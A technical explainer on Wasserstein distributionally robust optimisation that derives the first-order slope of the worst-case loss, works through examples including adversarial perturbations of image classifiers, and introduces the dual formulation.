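# First-order estimates of worst-case loss under distributional uncertainty

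## What is a worst-case loss over nearby data distributions?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is used for problems in which the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. The modeller chooses a set of plausible distributions, finds each candidate model's largest expected loss over that set, and picks the model for which this worst case is smallest. Computing the worst case exactly usually takes a lot of computation. When the set is small, the modeller can approximate it with less computation by taking the expected loss under one assumed distribution and adding a correction proportional to the distance the data may move.

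One example is an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The loss f(x, θ) is high when a network with parameters θ gives the correct label of image x little probability. Training adjusts θ to lower the expected loss E_P[f(X, θ)], where the distribution P puts equal weight on each training image. The images the network is later used on will differ a little, perhaps because they come from another camera or because somebody has altered them. They follow some other, unknown distribution Q. DRO therefore uses P only as a reference distribution and defines an uncertainty set around it (much of the literature says "ambiguity set"). This set is usually a ball that contains every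 distribution within a distance δ of P. The radius δ is called the budget.

### Distance as the cost of moving mass

Everything then depends on what "distance" means. The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as mass lying at various places, and measures the effort of rearranging one distribution into another. A plan for doing so goes by the name of a coupling: a joint distribution π of a pair (X, Y) in which X follows P and Y follows Q, so that π records how much mass travels from each place to each other place. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a long survey of the field, give the standard definition for an order p ≥ 1, which for movements measured by a norm reads

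W_p(P, Q) = inf over couplings π of ( E_π[ ‖X − Y‖ᵖ ] )^(1/p),

where "inf" means the lowest value that any plan can reach or approach.

Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 10 on a line, and Q has half at 1 and half at 13. The best plan sends 0 to 1 and 10 to 13, moves of length 1 and 3. At order p = 1 the distance is the average move length, 2. The crossed plan, 0 to 13 and 10 to 1, would average 11. At p = 2 the distance is the root of the average squared length, √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.24. Long moves weigh more heavily as p grows, and at p = ∞ the distance is the longest move in the best plan, here 3. So for a fixed radius δ the ball shrinks as p rises. With δ = 2.5, for example, Q lies inside the ball for p = 1 and p = 2 but outside it for p = ∞.

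For labelled images, the usual convention sets the distance between two images with different labels to infinity. Probability mass can then move from one image labelled "cat" to another, but not to an image labelled "dog".

With the ball in place, the value function for a fixed model is the worst expected loss inside it,

V(δ) = sup { E_Q[f(X, θ)] : W_p(P, Q) ≤ δ },

where "sup" is the highest value reached or approached. If the modeller also chooses θ, then V(δ) is the smallest such worst case, inf over θ of the same supremum. At δ = 0 the ball contains only P, and V(0) is the ordinary training problem.

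### Moving the data points instead

A distribution is an awkward thing to optimise over, and the problem has an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, write it as

V(δ) = sup { E[f(X + Z, θ)] : E[‖Z‖ᵖ] ≤ δᵖ }.

Each data point X becomes X + Z, where the average p-th power of the size of Z is at most δᵖ. X + Z must also be a valid data point; for example, a pixel value cannot exceed 1. The two forms agree because any coupling (X, Y) gives a displacement Z = Y − X with the same average p-th power of distance, and any displacement Z gives a coupling of P with the distribution of X + Z.

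Z may be random even when X is known, so the mass at a single data point can split between two places. For example, suppose the only data point is at 0, and the loss is zero out to distance 1, rises linearly to 1 at distance 2, and stays at 1 beyond that. With p = 2 and δ = 1, moving the whole point by 1 leaves the loss at zero. Moving a quarter of its mass to distance 2 uses the same budget (¼ × 2² = 1) and raises the expected loss to ¼.

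Forbidding splits has little effect in a large data set. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, a 2017 workshop paper by Staib and Jegelka, adapts an earlier result to show that it lowers the worst-case loss by at most LD/n, where n is the number of data points, L bounds how fast the loss can change and D bounds how far one point can move. If no single point of the reference distribution has positive weight, splitting is unnecessary for suitably continuous objectives. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) shows that shifts in which Z is a fixed function of X already reach the supremum in this case.

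### Norms for movements, dual norms for gradients

The size ‖Z‖ is measured with a norm. For images the common choice is ℓ∞, the largest change to any one of the 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every channel of every pixel to change at once by up to 8 steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The main alternative is the Euclidean norm ℓ₂, whose budgets can't be compared directly with ℓ∞ budgets. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, roughly equate changing a third of an image's pixels by 4/255 with an ℓ₂ movement of about 1/2.

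Each norm on movements has a partner that measures gradients. If g is the gradient of the loss at an image, a small movement z changes the loss by about ⟨g, z⟩, the sum of the products of their entries. The dual norm of g is the largest such change that a movement of size 1 can produce:

‖g‖∗ = sup { ⟨g, z⟩ : ‖z‖ ≤ 1 }.

If the gradient is g = (3, −1, 0.5) and the ℓ∞ allowance is 0.1, the movement that raises the loss most is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which uses the full allowance in every coordinate and matches the signs of g. The loss rises by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45, which is 0.1 times the ℓ₁ norm of g (the sum of its absolute entries), because ℓ₁ is dual to ℓ∞. Under an ℓ₂ allowance of 0.1, the movement that raises the loss most points along g and raises it by about 0.32, which is 0.1 times the ℓ₂ norm of g, because ℓ₂ is its own dual. In general, ℓ_r is dual to ℓ_s when 1/r + 1/s = 1.

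The same arithmetic applies across images as well as pixels. The budget limits the average p-th power of the movements, and gradient sizes are averaged using the conjugate exponent q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, p = 2 gives q = 2, and p = ∞ gives q = 1. Bai and colleagues suggest reading r as flexibility between pixels and p as flexibility between images, which helps distinguish the two.

### Pointwise and distributional attackers

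Most research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model err, assumes a pointwise threat model, in which the attacker may move each input by at most δ. The worst-case loss is then E_P[ sup { f(X + z, θ) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ } ], which equals V(δ) at order p = ∞. In a distributional threat model, p is finite, and the attacker may move some inputs by more than δ as long as the average p-th power of the distances is at most δᵖ.

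At the same δ, the distributional attacker is at least as strong as the pointwise attacker, because it can move easy inputs less and hard ones more. Suppose there are two images, δ = 1 and p = 2. The classifier fails on one image after a movement of 0.2 and on the other only after 1.3. The pointwise attacker can cause an error only on the first. The distributional attacker can cause errors on both by moving them 0.2 and 1.3, since the mean square is (0.04 + 1.69)/2 = 0.865, which is below 1. It can also have an advantage when all images are equally hard. If every image in a large set requires a movement of 2, the pointwise attacker cannot cause any errors, while the distributional attacker can lower accuracy by 25 percentage points by moving a quarter of the images by 2 and leaving the rest alone.

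Staib and Jegelka prove the general statement for every p, with equality at p = ∞. In their proof, T sends each input to the worst point within δ of it. No input moves further than δ, so the average p-th power of the distances moved is at most δᵖ, and the resulting distribution lies inside the Wasserstein ball. The distributional attacker can therefore do anything the pointwise attacker can. Staib and Jegelka also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against distributional attackers of order 2, 3, 4 and 7 with an overall budget of 0.1. Consistent with this result, the movements of individual images clustered more tightly around 0.1 as p grew.

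The advantage of finite p disappears when the loss is linear in the data. The expected value of a linear loss depends only on the mean, and *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) proves that the means of all distributions in a Wasserstein ball fill exactly a norm ball of the same radius, whatever p is. An attacker therefore does just as well by pushing every point equally. Finite p gives the attacker extra strength when the loss is more sensitive to movement at some inputs than at others, which is common in neural networks.

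Measured accuracy is much lower under the order-2 attack than under the pointwise attack. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) attacked five networks that already had good pointwise robustness, using ℓ∞ movements and δ = 8/255 throughout. One network classified 84.92% of clean test images correctly, 57.05% under the pointwise attack and 42.99% under the order-2 attack. Across the five, the order-2 attack lowered accuracy by between 14 and 18 percentage points more than the pointwise attack did. These accuracies were measured under particular attack algorithms, so the true worst case is at least as bad for both threats, and the true gap could be somewhat different. Still, good accuracy under the pointwise attack is plainly weak evidence of robustness to the order-2 threat.

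### Reasons for using an uncertainty set

One reason to consider nearby distributions is sampling error. Kuhn and colleagues note that a decision optimised for a single distribution can be sensitive to errors in that distribution, which is called overfitting in machine learning. The distance between a sample and the true distribution shrinks as data accumulate, so a ball of suitable radius around the sample contains the true distribution with high probability. If the true distribution lies within δ₁ of the training data, a model that withstands shifts of up to δ₁ + δ₂ from the training data also withstands shifts of up to δ₂ from the true distribution.

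For images, this argument is weaker than it seems. Bai and colleagues quote a general bound on the expected distance that shrinks as N^(−1/n), where N is the number of samples and n is the dimension. With n = 3,072, halving the bound takes 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. A radius chosen from this bound would be useless in practice, though sharper results exist under extra assumptions about the loss and the data.

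Shifted data and deliberate attack are probably the better reasons in this setting. Cameras change, records contain errors, and models of any system simplify it. The Wasserstein ball has a clear advantage here because it contains distributions made of new images, whereas balls built from divergences such as Kullback–Leibler only reweight the images already in the data set. For deliberate attack, Staib and Jegelka's paper and, at about the same time, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) brought Wasserstein DRO to neural networks. The distributional attacker is a demanding assumption, though, because the attacker has to know the data distribution as well as the network to decide where to save effort.

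Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early uncertainty sets likewise fixed a few moments, but very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets stay large however much data arrives. With a ball, the modeller can shrink the radius as data accumulates. The choice of radius matters a good deal. In one portfolio problem they describe, an investor who lets the Wasserstein radius grow without limit ends up dividing the money equally among all assets, regardless of the data.

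### Replacing the worst case by its tangent

The supremum in V(δ) runs over infinitely many distributions. Even if we consider only moved copies of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, we must choose about 154 million numbers, and the loss is not concave in them. At p = ∞ the problem separates into one small search per image, but at finite p the images share a limit on movement, so moving one further leaves less for the others. In training, the whole calculation must be redone each time θ changes. Duality replaces the constraint with a penalty on movement and removes the search over distributions, but it leaves a hard maximisation at each data point.

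For small δ there is another way. V(0) is the ordinary expected loss, which is easy to compute. If V has a slope Υ at zero, then

V(δ) ≈ V(0) + δΥ,

and Υ, the sensitivity, turns out to need only the gradients of the loss with respect to the data. When all the reference mass sits at a single point x on a line, Υ is just |f′(x)|. With the loss x² and the point at 3, the exact worst case at order 2 is (3 + δ)² and the tangent is 9 + 6δ. At δ = 0.1 these give 9.61 and 9.60. At δ = 3 they give 36 and 27, so the tangent is a tool for small budgets.

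Since the 1970s, researchers in parametric programming have studied how the solution of an optimisation problem changes when a numerical parameter does. In *Optimal Transport perspective on robustness of stochastic optimization problems to model uncertainty*, Obłój (2023) compares a parametric derivative of this kind with a non-parametric one for the price of a call option, a contract that pays out if a share ends above an agreed price. The parametric derivative varies only the volatility of the standard log-normal model, while the non-parametric one lets the whole distribution move within a Wasserstein ball, with its mean held fixed. For volatility 0.2, one year to run and an agreed price 20% above today's, his formulas give a parametric slope of about 0.29 and a non-parametric slope of about 0.36 (with today's price set to 1). The non-parametric slope is larger because it also covers departures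 from the log-normal family.

The idea's other source is robust statistics. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the entire distribution and studied what is essentially its first derivative. The influence curve at y is the rate at which an estimate changes when a vanishing fraction of the data is replaced by an observation at y. For the mean, it is y minus the mean, which is unbounded, so one extreme observation can badly distort an average. Hampel's perturbation moves a small fraction of the data any distance, whereas a small Wasserstein budget at p = ∞ lets all of the data move a short distance. Bartl and colleagues, who derived the slope Υ for Wasserstein balls, also connect the two by showing that averaging the change in the influence curve along the loss gradient gives, to first order, the shift in the fitted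 parameter needed for robustness.

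## What is the first-order formula, and why does it hold?

The slope of the worst-case loss at zero budget is a kind of average gradient size. For a fixed model with parameters θ it equals

Υ(θ) = ( E_P[ ‖∇ₓf(X, θ)‖∗^q ] )^(1/q),

where ∇ₓf is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. With p = 2 this is the root mean square of the gradient sizes, and with p = ∞ it is their plain average. When the modeller also chooses θ, the theorem of Bartl and colleagues gives

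V′(0) = Υ = inf { Υ(θ₀) : θ₀ minimises E_P[f(X, θ)] }.

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the ordinary training problem. The modeller minimises the expected loss under P, computes one gradient per data point at the solution, and averages. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) had already found the same gradient term for reference distributions that consist of finitely many data points. Bartl and colleagues allow any reference distribution with a finite p-th moment.

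### What the theorem assumes

The order p must lie strictly between 1 and infinity, since the formula can fail at p = 1. The loss also needs a gradient in x that varies continuously with both x and θ. Many neural networks break this condition because they use the function max(u, 0), which has a kink at zero. For example, if f(x) = max(x, 0), the only data point is at 0, and p = 2, then the exact worst case is δ, so the slope is 1. Standard software returns a gradient of 0 at the kink, which would make the estimate 0. Data points rarely sit exactly on a kink, which limits the problem. For Euclidean movements and a reference distribution with a density, Bartl and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the gradient is discontinuous only on a set of volume zero.

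This extension applies to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share α of outcomes. An outcome contributes to this average only if its loss exceeds a threshold, so the function has a kink at the threshold. For the portfolio z with the smallest expected shortfall, the slope is |z|/α^(1/p). The gradient is zero below the threshold and has the same size everywhere above it, so an attacker would move only the worst outcomes, each by δ/α^(1/p). At α = 5% and p = 2, the slope is about 4.5|z|, compared with |z| for the same portfolio's average loss over all outcomes.

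The gradient must also grow no faster than the (p−1)-th power of x. Specifically, for θ in any bounded region, there is a constant c with |∇ₓf(x, θ)| ≤ c(1 + |x|^(p−1)). The loss then grows at most like |x|ᵖ. Gao and colleagues note that the worst-case loss is infinite if the loss grows at a higher order than p. For example, let f(x) = |x|³ with p = 2 and the only data point at 0. An attacker can move a share δ²/M² of the mass to distance M. This uses exactly the mean-square budget δ² and gives an expected loss of δ²M, which grows without bound as M increases. For images, the growth condition holds whenever the gradient is continuous, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

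The remaining main assumption is that an optimal robust model exists for every small enough δ, and that along any sequence of budgets shrinking to zero, some subsequence of these models converges to a model that is optimal at δ = 0. This holds for a continuous loss that grows at most like |x|ᵖ if the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded, or if the expected loss goes to infinity whenever the parameters do. It holds automatically for a fixed model. Neural networks trained without a limit on their weights often satisfy neither condition. In a network built from max(u, 0), multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged (if the biases are rescaled to match), so the parameters can go to infinity without changing the expected loss. The assumption holds again if the weights are capped.

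The formula also requires that the set of valid data points be closed and convex, and that the reference distribution put no mass on its boundary. Many real photographs violate the second condition, because an image with a completely black pixel lies on the boundary of the cube of valid images. For example, with a single pixel at 0 and the loss f(x) = −x, the gradient has size 1, but every valid movement lowers the loss, so the true slope is 0. In such cases the formula still gives an upper bound on the slope, because the first half of the proof below doesn't use the boundary condition.

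Bartl and colleagues also assume that the norm is strictly convex, meaning that its unit ball has no flat faces, which excludes the ℓ∞ norm. Bai and colleagues restate the result for ℓ∞ movements, and also for p = ∞, assuming that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple L of the distance moved. Strict convexity guarantees that each gradient has a unique best direction of movement, but the slope can be computed from any best direction. For ℓ∞, the signs of the gradient's entries give one.

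### Upper bound: no attacker can gain more

The first half of the proof shows that, to first order, displacing the data within the budget raises the loss by at most δΥ.

Let θ₀ be any model that is optimal at zero budget, and write f(x) for f(x, θ₀). V(δ) is at most θ₀'s worst-case loss at budget δ, since another model may do better at that budget. V(0) equals θ₀'s ordinary loss. Therefore V(δ) − V(0) is at most the largest value of E[f(X + Z) − f(X)] over displacements Z with E[‖Z‖ᵖ] ≤ δᵖ.

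By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the loss is the sum of the small changes along the straight line from X to X + Z:

f(X + Z) − f(X) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇f(X + tZ), Z⟩ dt.

The set of valid data points is convex, so the line stays inside it. The definition of the dual norm gives ⟨g, z⟩ ≤ ‖g‖∗ ‖z‖. So at each t the expected integrand is at most E[ ‖∇f(X + tZ)‖∗ ‖Z‖ ], the average of gradient size times movement size.

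Hölder's inequality separates the two. For non-negative random quantities A and B it states that E[AB] ≤ (E[A^q])^(1/q) (E[Bᵖ])^(1/p). Here A is the gradient size and B the movement size, and the factor with B is at most δ. This gives

E[f(X + Z) − f(X)] ≤ δ ∫₀¹ ( E[ ‖∇f(X + tZ)‖∗^q ] )^(1/q) dt.

The right-hand side differs from δΥ(θ₀) only in that its gradients are taken at the displaced points X + tZ instead of at X. As δ shrinks, the average size of the displacements goes to zero, and by continuity the gradients approach those at X. An attacker could still move a tiny share of the mass very far, to points with enormous gradients, but the growth condition ensures that the effect of this vanishes in the limit. Since q(p − 1) = p, the condition bounds the q-th power of the gradient's size by a constant times 1 + |X|ᵖ + |Z|ᵖ, and the average of |Z|ᵖ goes to zero with δ. So the integral converges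 to Υ(θ₀). The argument works for every optimal θ₀, including the one with the smallest Υ(θ₀).

### Lower bound: a shift that achieves the gain

The second half constructs a displacement that gains δΥ. For each gradient g let h(g) be a movement of size 1 in the best direction, so that ⟨g, h(g)⟩ = ‖g‖∗. For Euclidean movements h(g) is g divided by its length, and for ℓ∞ movements it consists of the signs of the entries of g. Move each data point x to x + δT(x), where

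T(x) = h(∇f(x)) · ( ‖∇f(x)‖∗ / Υ )^(q−1).

Every point moves in the direction that raises its own loss fastest, and the length of the move is proportional to the gradient size to the power q − 1. Points with zero gradient stay where they are. (If Υ itself is zero there is nothing to prove, since V never falls as the budget grows.)

We need to check that this shift is affordable. Because h has size 1, the average p-th power of the movements is

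E[ ‖δT(X)‖ᵖ ] = δᵖ E[ ‖∇f(X)‖∗^(p(q−1)) ] / Υ^(p(q−1)).

Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, we have p + q = pq, so p(q − 1) = q. The expectation is then E[ ‖∇f(X)‖∗^q ], which is Υ^q by definition. The denominator is also Υ^q, so the two cancel, leaving δᵖ, and the shift uses exactly the whole budget.

Its first-order gain is the average product of each gradient with its movement:

δ E[ ⟨∇f(X), T(X)⟩ ] = δ E[ ‖∇f(X)‖∗^q ] / Υ^(q−1) = δ Υ^q / Υ^(q−1) = δΥ.

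For a fixed model this completes the proof. If the modeller can respond by choosing another model, one more step is necessary. Let θ_δ be the best model at budget δ. Its worst-case loss is at least its loss on the shifted data, and its ordinary loss is at least V(0), so

V(δ) − V(0) ≥ E[ f(X + δT(X), θ_δ) − f(X, θ_δ) ].

By assumption, a subsequence of θ_δ converges to a model θ₀ that is optimal at zero budget, and we build T from the gradients for θ₀. The right-hand side divided by δ converges to Υ(θ₀), which is at least the infimum in the theorem, so the upper and lower bounds agree.

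When the valid data points form a bounded region, the shift might push some points out of it. Bartl and colleagues avoid this by moving a point x only if it is at least √δ from the boundary and |T(x)| is at most 1/√δ. Each move is then no longer than √δ, so every point stays inside. The share of mass left unmoved shrinks to zero with δ, so the limit doesn't change.

Bai and colleagues' theorem also states that the expected loss on data shifted in this way equals V(δ) up to an error smaller than first order, and they use this shift in their attacks on image classifiers. Sauldubois shows that, under stronger assumptions, the same shift also gives the second-order term.

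### Why the length is a power of the gradient

The power q − 1 comes from how the attacker should divide the budget. Suppose data point i has gradient size gᵢ and moves a distance mᵢ. Moving it slightly further gains gᵢ per unit of distance and uses budget at the rate p·mᵢ^(p−1). If one point had a higher gain per unit of budget than another, the attacker could do better by shifting budget to the point with the higher gain. Therefore, at the best allocation, the ratio gᵢ / mᵢ^(p−1) is the same for all points that move. This makes mᵢ proportional to gᵢ^(1/(p−1)), and 1/(p − 1) equals q − 1.

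At p = 2 the movements are proportional to the gradients. At p = 4 they are proportional to the cube roots of the gradients, which makes them more even, and at p = ∞ all points with a non-zero gradient move the same distance. The best direction within a single image follows the same pattern. If movements are measured in ℓ_r and gradients in ℓ_s, with 1/r + 1/s = 1, each entry of the movement has the same sign as the corresponding gradient entry gⱼ and a size proportional to |gⱼ|^(s−1).

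Kuhn and colleagues derive the same slope by replacing the limit on the attacker's movement with a penalty weighted by λ. With p = 2 and the loss replaced by its linear approximation, moving a point with gradient size g a distance m increases the penalized loss by gm − λm². This increase is largest at m = g/(2λ), where it equals g²/(4λ). Averaging over points and adding λδ², the penalty at the movement limit, gives λδ² + Υ²/(4λ). The smallest value over λ is δΥ, at λ = Υ/(2δ).

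### Three data points

Suppose the reference distribution puts equal weight on three data points with loss gradients of size 1, 2 and 2. For p = 2, the mean square of these sizes is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, so the slope is √3 ≈ 1.73. The worst-case shift moves each point by its gradient times δ/√3, which is about 0.58δ for the first point and 1.15δ for each of the others. The mean square of these movements is (⅓ + 4/3 + 4/3)δ²/3 = δ², as required.

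Other ways of using the same budget gain less. If the attacker moves all three points by δ, the average gain is (1 + 2 + 2)δ/3 ≈ 1.67δ. If the attacker leaves the first point alone and moves the other two by 1.22δ each, the average gain is 1.63δ, and using the whole budget on one of the steeper points gives 1.15δ.

| Order p | Conjugate exponent q | Move of the point with gradient 1 | Move of each point with gradient 2 | Slope Υ |
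|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.31δ | 1.26δ | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.58δ | 1.15δ | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 0.84δ | 1.06δ | 1.69 |
| ∞ | 1 | δ | δ | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |

The slope falls as p rises, because the ball shrinks and the attacker has less freedom to favour steep points. The fall is modest here because the gradients are similar in size. If all three were equal, the slope would not depend on p. If only one in a hundred points had a non-zero gradient, of size 1, the slope would be 0.1 at p = 2 and 0.01 at p = ∞.

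In classification, gradient sizes can differ a lot between examples. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), the gradient has size ‖θ‖∗/(1 + e^m). The margin m is positive for a correctly classified example and increases with the classifier's confidence in the correct label. With ‖θ‖∗ = 1 and three examples at margins 3, 0 and −2, the gradient sizes are about 0.05, 0.50 and 0.88. At p = 2 the slope is 0.59 and the examples move by 0.08δ, 0.85δ and 1.50δ. These moves maximise the expected loss, but they are a poor way to cause additional errors because the example that moves furthest is already misclassified.

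### A check against an exact answer

For a quadratic loss, we can compare the formula with the exact worst case at every budget. Let f(x) = x², let P be the standard normal distribution, and take p = 2. The gradient is 2x, so Υ = √(E[4X²]) = 2. Since V(0) = E[X²] = 1, the first-order estimate is 1 + 2δ.

The exact value follows from the expansion E[(X + Z)²] = 1 + 2E[XZ] + E[Z²]. The last term is at most δ², and E[XZ] is at most δ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2), so the worst case is at most 1 + 2δ + δ² = (1 + δ)². The shift from the proof, T(x) = 2x/2 = x, attains this bound by moving every point x to (1 + δ)x. The worst-case distribution is therefore normal with standard deviation 1 + δ.

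At δ = 0.1 the exact value is 1.21 and the estimate is 1.20. At δ = 1 they are 4 and 3. The gradient of this loss grows linearly in x, which is the fastest growth that p = 2 allows. At p = 1.5 the worst-case loss would be infinite for every positive budget.

The pointwise attacker (p = ∞) moves every point away from zero by δ. The expected loss becomes E[(|X| + δ)²], which is about 1 + 1.60δ + δ², and the formula gives the slope at δ = 0, E[2|X|] ≈ 1.60. At δ = 0.1, the exact loss is 1.17 and the estimate is 1.16. The order-2 attacker raises the expected loss more by moving outlying points, where the loss is steep, further than points near zero.

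### Why re-optimising the model brings no first-order gain

When the budget rises from zero to δ, the modeller can switch to a more robust model. The formula contains no term for this because switching does not change the value function's slope at zero. Bartl and colleagues define a second value function in which the modeller may only use models that are optimal at δ = 0, and find that it has the same slope at zero as the original.

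This is an instance of the envelope theorem, which describes how a problem's optimal value responds to a change in one of its inputs. If an optimal model θ₀ lies in the interior of the allowed set, the expected loss is flat in θ at θ₀. Changing the parameters by an amount of order δ therefore raises the ordinary loss only by order δ². It also changes the slope Υ(θ) by order δ, but the slope is multiplied by δ in the worst-case loss, so this benefit is also of order δ².

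Linear regression provides an example with exact numbers. Suppose y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts y by ax. The loss is the squared error, the attacker may change x but not y, and p = 2. An identity that Bartl and colleagues quote from earlier work gives the worst-case loss of the coefficient a as

( √(1 + (1 − a)²) + δ|a| )².

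At zero budget the best coefficient is a = 1, with expected loss 1 and slope 2. If the modeller keeps a = 1, the worst-case loss is (1 + δ)², or 1.21 at δ = 0.1. Minimising over a lowers it to 1 + 2δ√(1 − δ²), or 1.199 at δ = 0.1, a saving of 0.011. At δ = 0.01, a budget ten times smaller, the saving is about a hundred times smaller, roughly 0.0001. Both curves have the tangent 1 + 2δ at δ = 0, which is slightly too low for the fixed model and slightly too high for the re-optimised one.

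The best coefficient at δ = 0.1 is about 0.90, a change of 10%, even though re-optimising lowers the worst-case loss by less than 1%. The best model changes with δ, but one can estimate V(δ) without finding that model because re-optimising gives no first-order gain.

### When several models are optimal

If several models have the same lowest expected loss, the infimum in the theorem selects the one with the smallest slope. Suppose two models both have expected loss 0.200, with slopes 3 and 5. For small δ, their worst-case losses are about 0.200 + 3δ and 0.200 + 5δ. The modeller will choose the first for any small positive budget δ, so V′(0) = 3.

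A model that is only nearly optimal doesn't enter the formula, however robust it is. For example, a third model with expected loss 0.201 and slope 1 would be slightly worse than the other two at δ = 0, so V′(0) would still be 3, but it would have the lowest worst-case loss once δ exceeds about 0.0005. At δ = 0.01 its worst-case loss would be about 0.211, while the formula estimates V(δ) at 0.230. The theorem is still correct because it concerns the limit as δ goes to zero, but it can be informative over only a tiny range of budgets. Large neural networks probably have many nearly optimal solutions, so this seems a serious limitation when V(δ) includes the choice of model. It doesn't affect the estimate for a fixed, trained network.

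*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) treats the slope as a measure of robustness and suggests comparing models by plotting each one's expected loss against its slope. For small budgets, a decision that minimises the worst-case loss is close to the efficient frontier of this plot, where reducing the slope means accepting a higher expected loss. In the example, the model with slope 5 is clearly worse than the one with slope 3. The choice between a model with expected loss 0.200 and slope 3 and one with expected loss 0.201 and slope 1 depends on the budget.

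Two models can also have the same Υ without being equally robust. If a non-negative differentiable loss, such as the squared error, is zero at every training point, then each training point is a minimum of the loss and the gradient there is zero. Every model that fits the training data perfectly in this sense therefore has Υ = 0. Its worst-case loss still rises with δ, more slowly than linearly at first, but the slope is zero whether the model is robust or fragile.

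### The slope at a positive budget

The same reasoning gives the slope of V at a budget r > 0. Bartl and colleagues prove that when the budget rises slightly above r, the rate of increase is

V′(r+) = inf over θ_r of sup over Q_r of ( E_{Q_r}[ ‖∇ₓf(X, θ_r)‖∗^q ] )^(1/q).

Here θ_r ranges over the models that are optimal at budget r, and Q_r over the distributions in the ball of radius r that attain the worst case for θ_r. The average is now taken over Q_r instead of the reference distribution. The proof requires the gradient to grow slightly more slowly than before, like |x|^(p−1−ε) for some ε > 0, and the optimal models to converge as the budget falls to r.

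Q_r appears because an attacker who has used budget r has moved the data to Q_r and would use any extra budget to move them from there. By the triangle inequality, every distribution within δ of Q_r lies within r + δ of P. An attacker with budget r + δ can therefore do at least as well as one who starts at Q_r with budget δ, and the original theorem applies to this second attacker with Q_r as the reference distribution. Gradients at the original data points no longer apply, since the loss may be steeper or flatter where the data now lie.

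In the quadratic example, Q_r is the normal distribution with standard deviation 1 + r. The root mean square of 2x under Q_r is 2(1 + r), which is the derivative of (1 + r)². (The loss grows a little too fast for the theorem's conditions, but the formula still gives the right answer.) Under the reference distribution, the root mean square is 2. The first-order estimate uses this initial slope at every budget, so it underestimates the worst-case loss by δ².

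If several distributions attain the worst case, the attacker continues from the one where the loss is steepest. For instance, suppose p = ∞, there is a single data point at 0, and the highest loss within distance 1 occurs at both −1 and 1. If the loss is rising outwards at rate 3 on the left and rate 1 on the right, V increases at rate 3 just above r = 1 but at rate 1 just below it, where the loss is still higher on the right. This kink in V is why the theorem gives only the rate for an increase in the budget.

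The formula is circular as a way to compute V(r), because finding Q_r means solving the full robust problem at budget r, which already gives V(r). It is more useful for judging how much a small increase in the budget would raise the worst-case loss. Bai and colleagues use it to relate the training data to the true distribution. If the two are within ε of each other, then every distribution within δ of the true one is within δ + ε of the training data. The worst-case loss around the true distribution therefore exceeds that around the training data by at most about ε times the slope at δ, and that slope is at most L. They use a bound from earlier work on sampling error for the probability that the two are this close. Like the bound on the expected distance, it is nearly uninformative for images, because they have so many dimensions.

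## What does solving the full robust problem involve, and what does linearising save?

Duality reduces the search for the worst distribution to a search over one number, λ, with a separate maximisation at each data point. For some simple losses, a standard solver can then solve the problem exactly. For deep networks, training methods approximate the maximisations with many gradient steps per image, whereas the linear estimate takes one.

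### The dual problem

For a fixed model, with f(x) short for f(x, θ), the dual form is

V(δ) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λδᵖ + E_P[ sup over x′ of ( f(x′) − λ‖x′ − X‖ᵖ ) ] }.

With n data points, the expectation is an average of n suprema, one per point. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) proved a version for p = 1 and a finite data set. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016), which appeared within days of each other, then covered general reference distributions. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extended the result to several movement costs, each with its own budget.

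Half of the result is short. Suppose an attacker moves each X to Y and stays within the budget. Then, for any λ ≥ 0,

E[f(Y)] = E[ f(Y) − λ‖Y − X‖ᵖ ] + λE[ ‖Y − X‖ᵖ ].

The first term is at most the average of the suprema, and the second is at most λδᵖ. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on V(δ).

The best λ gives V(δ) exactly because V is concave as a function of u = δᵖ, whatever the shape of f. If an attacker mixes the worst distributions for two values of u in equal parts, the mixture's value of u is at most the average of the two, and its expected loss is the average of theirs. In the earlier quadratic example, (1 + δ)² is convex in δ, but with p = 2 it equals 1 + 2√u + u, which is concave in u. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so if λ is the slope of the tangent at u = δᵖ, then V(δ) − λδᵖ is the most that an attacker can achieve with no limit on movement but a penalty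 of λ per unit of u. Without a shared limit, the attacker can treat each data point separately, which gives the average of the suprema.

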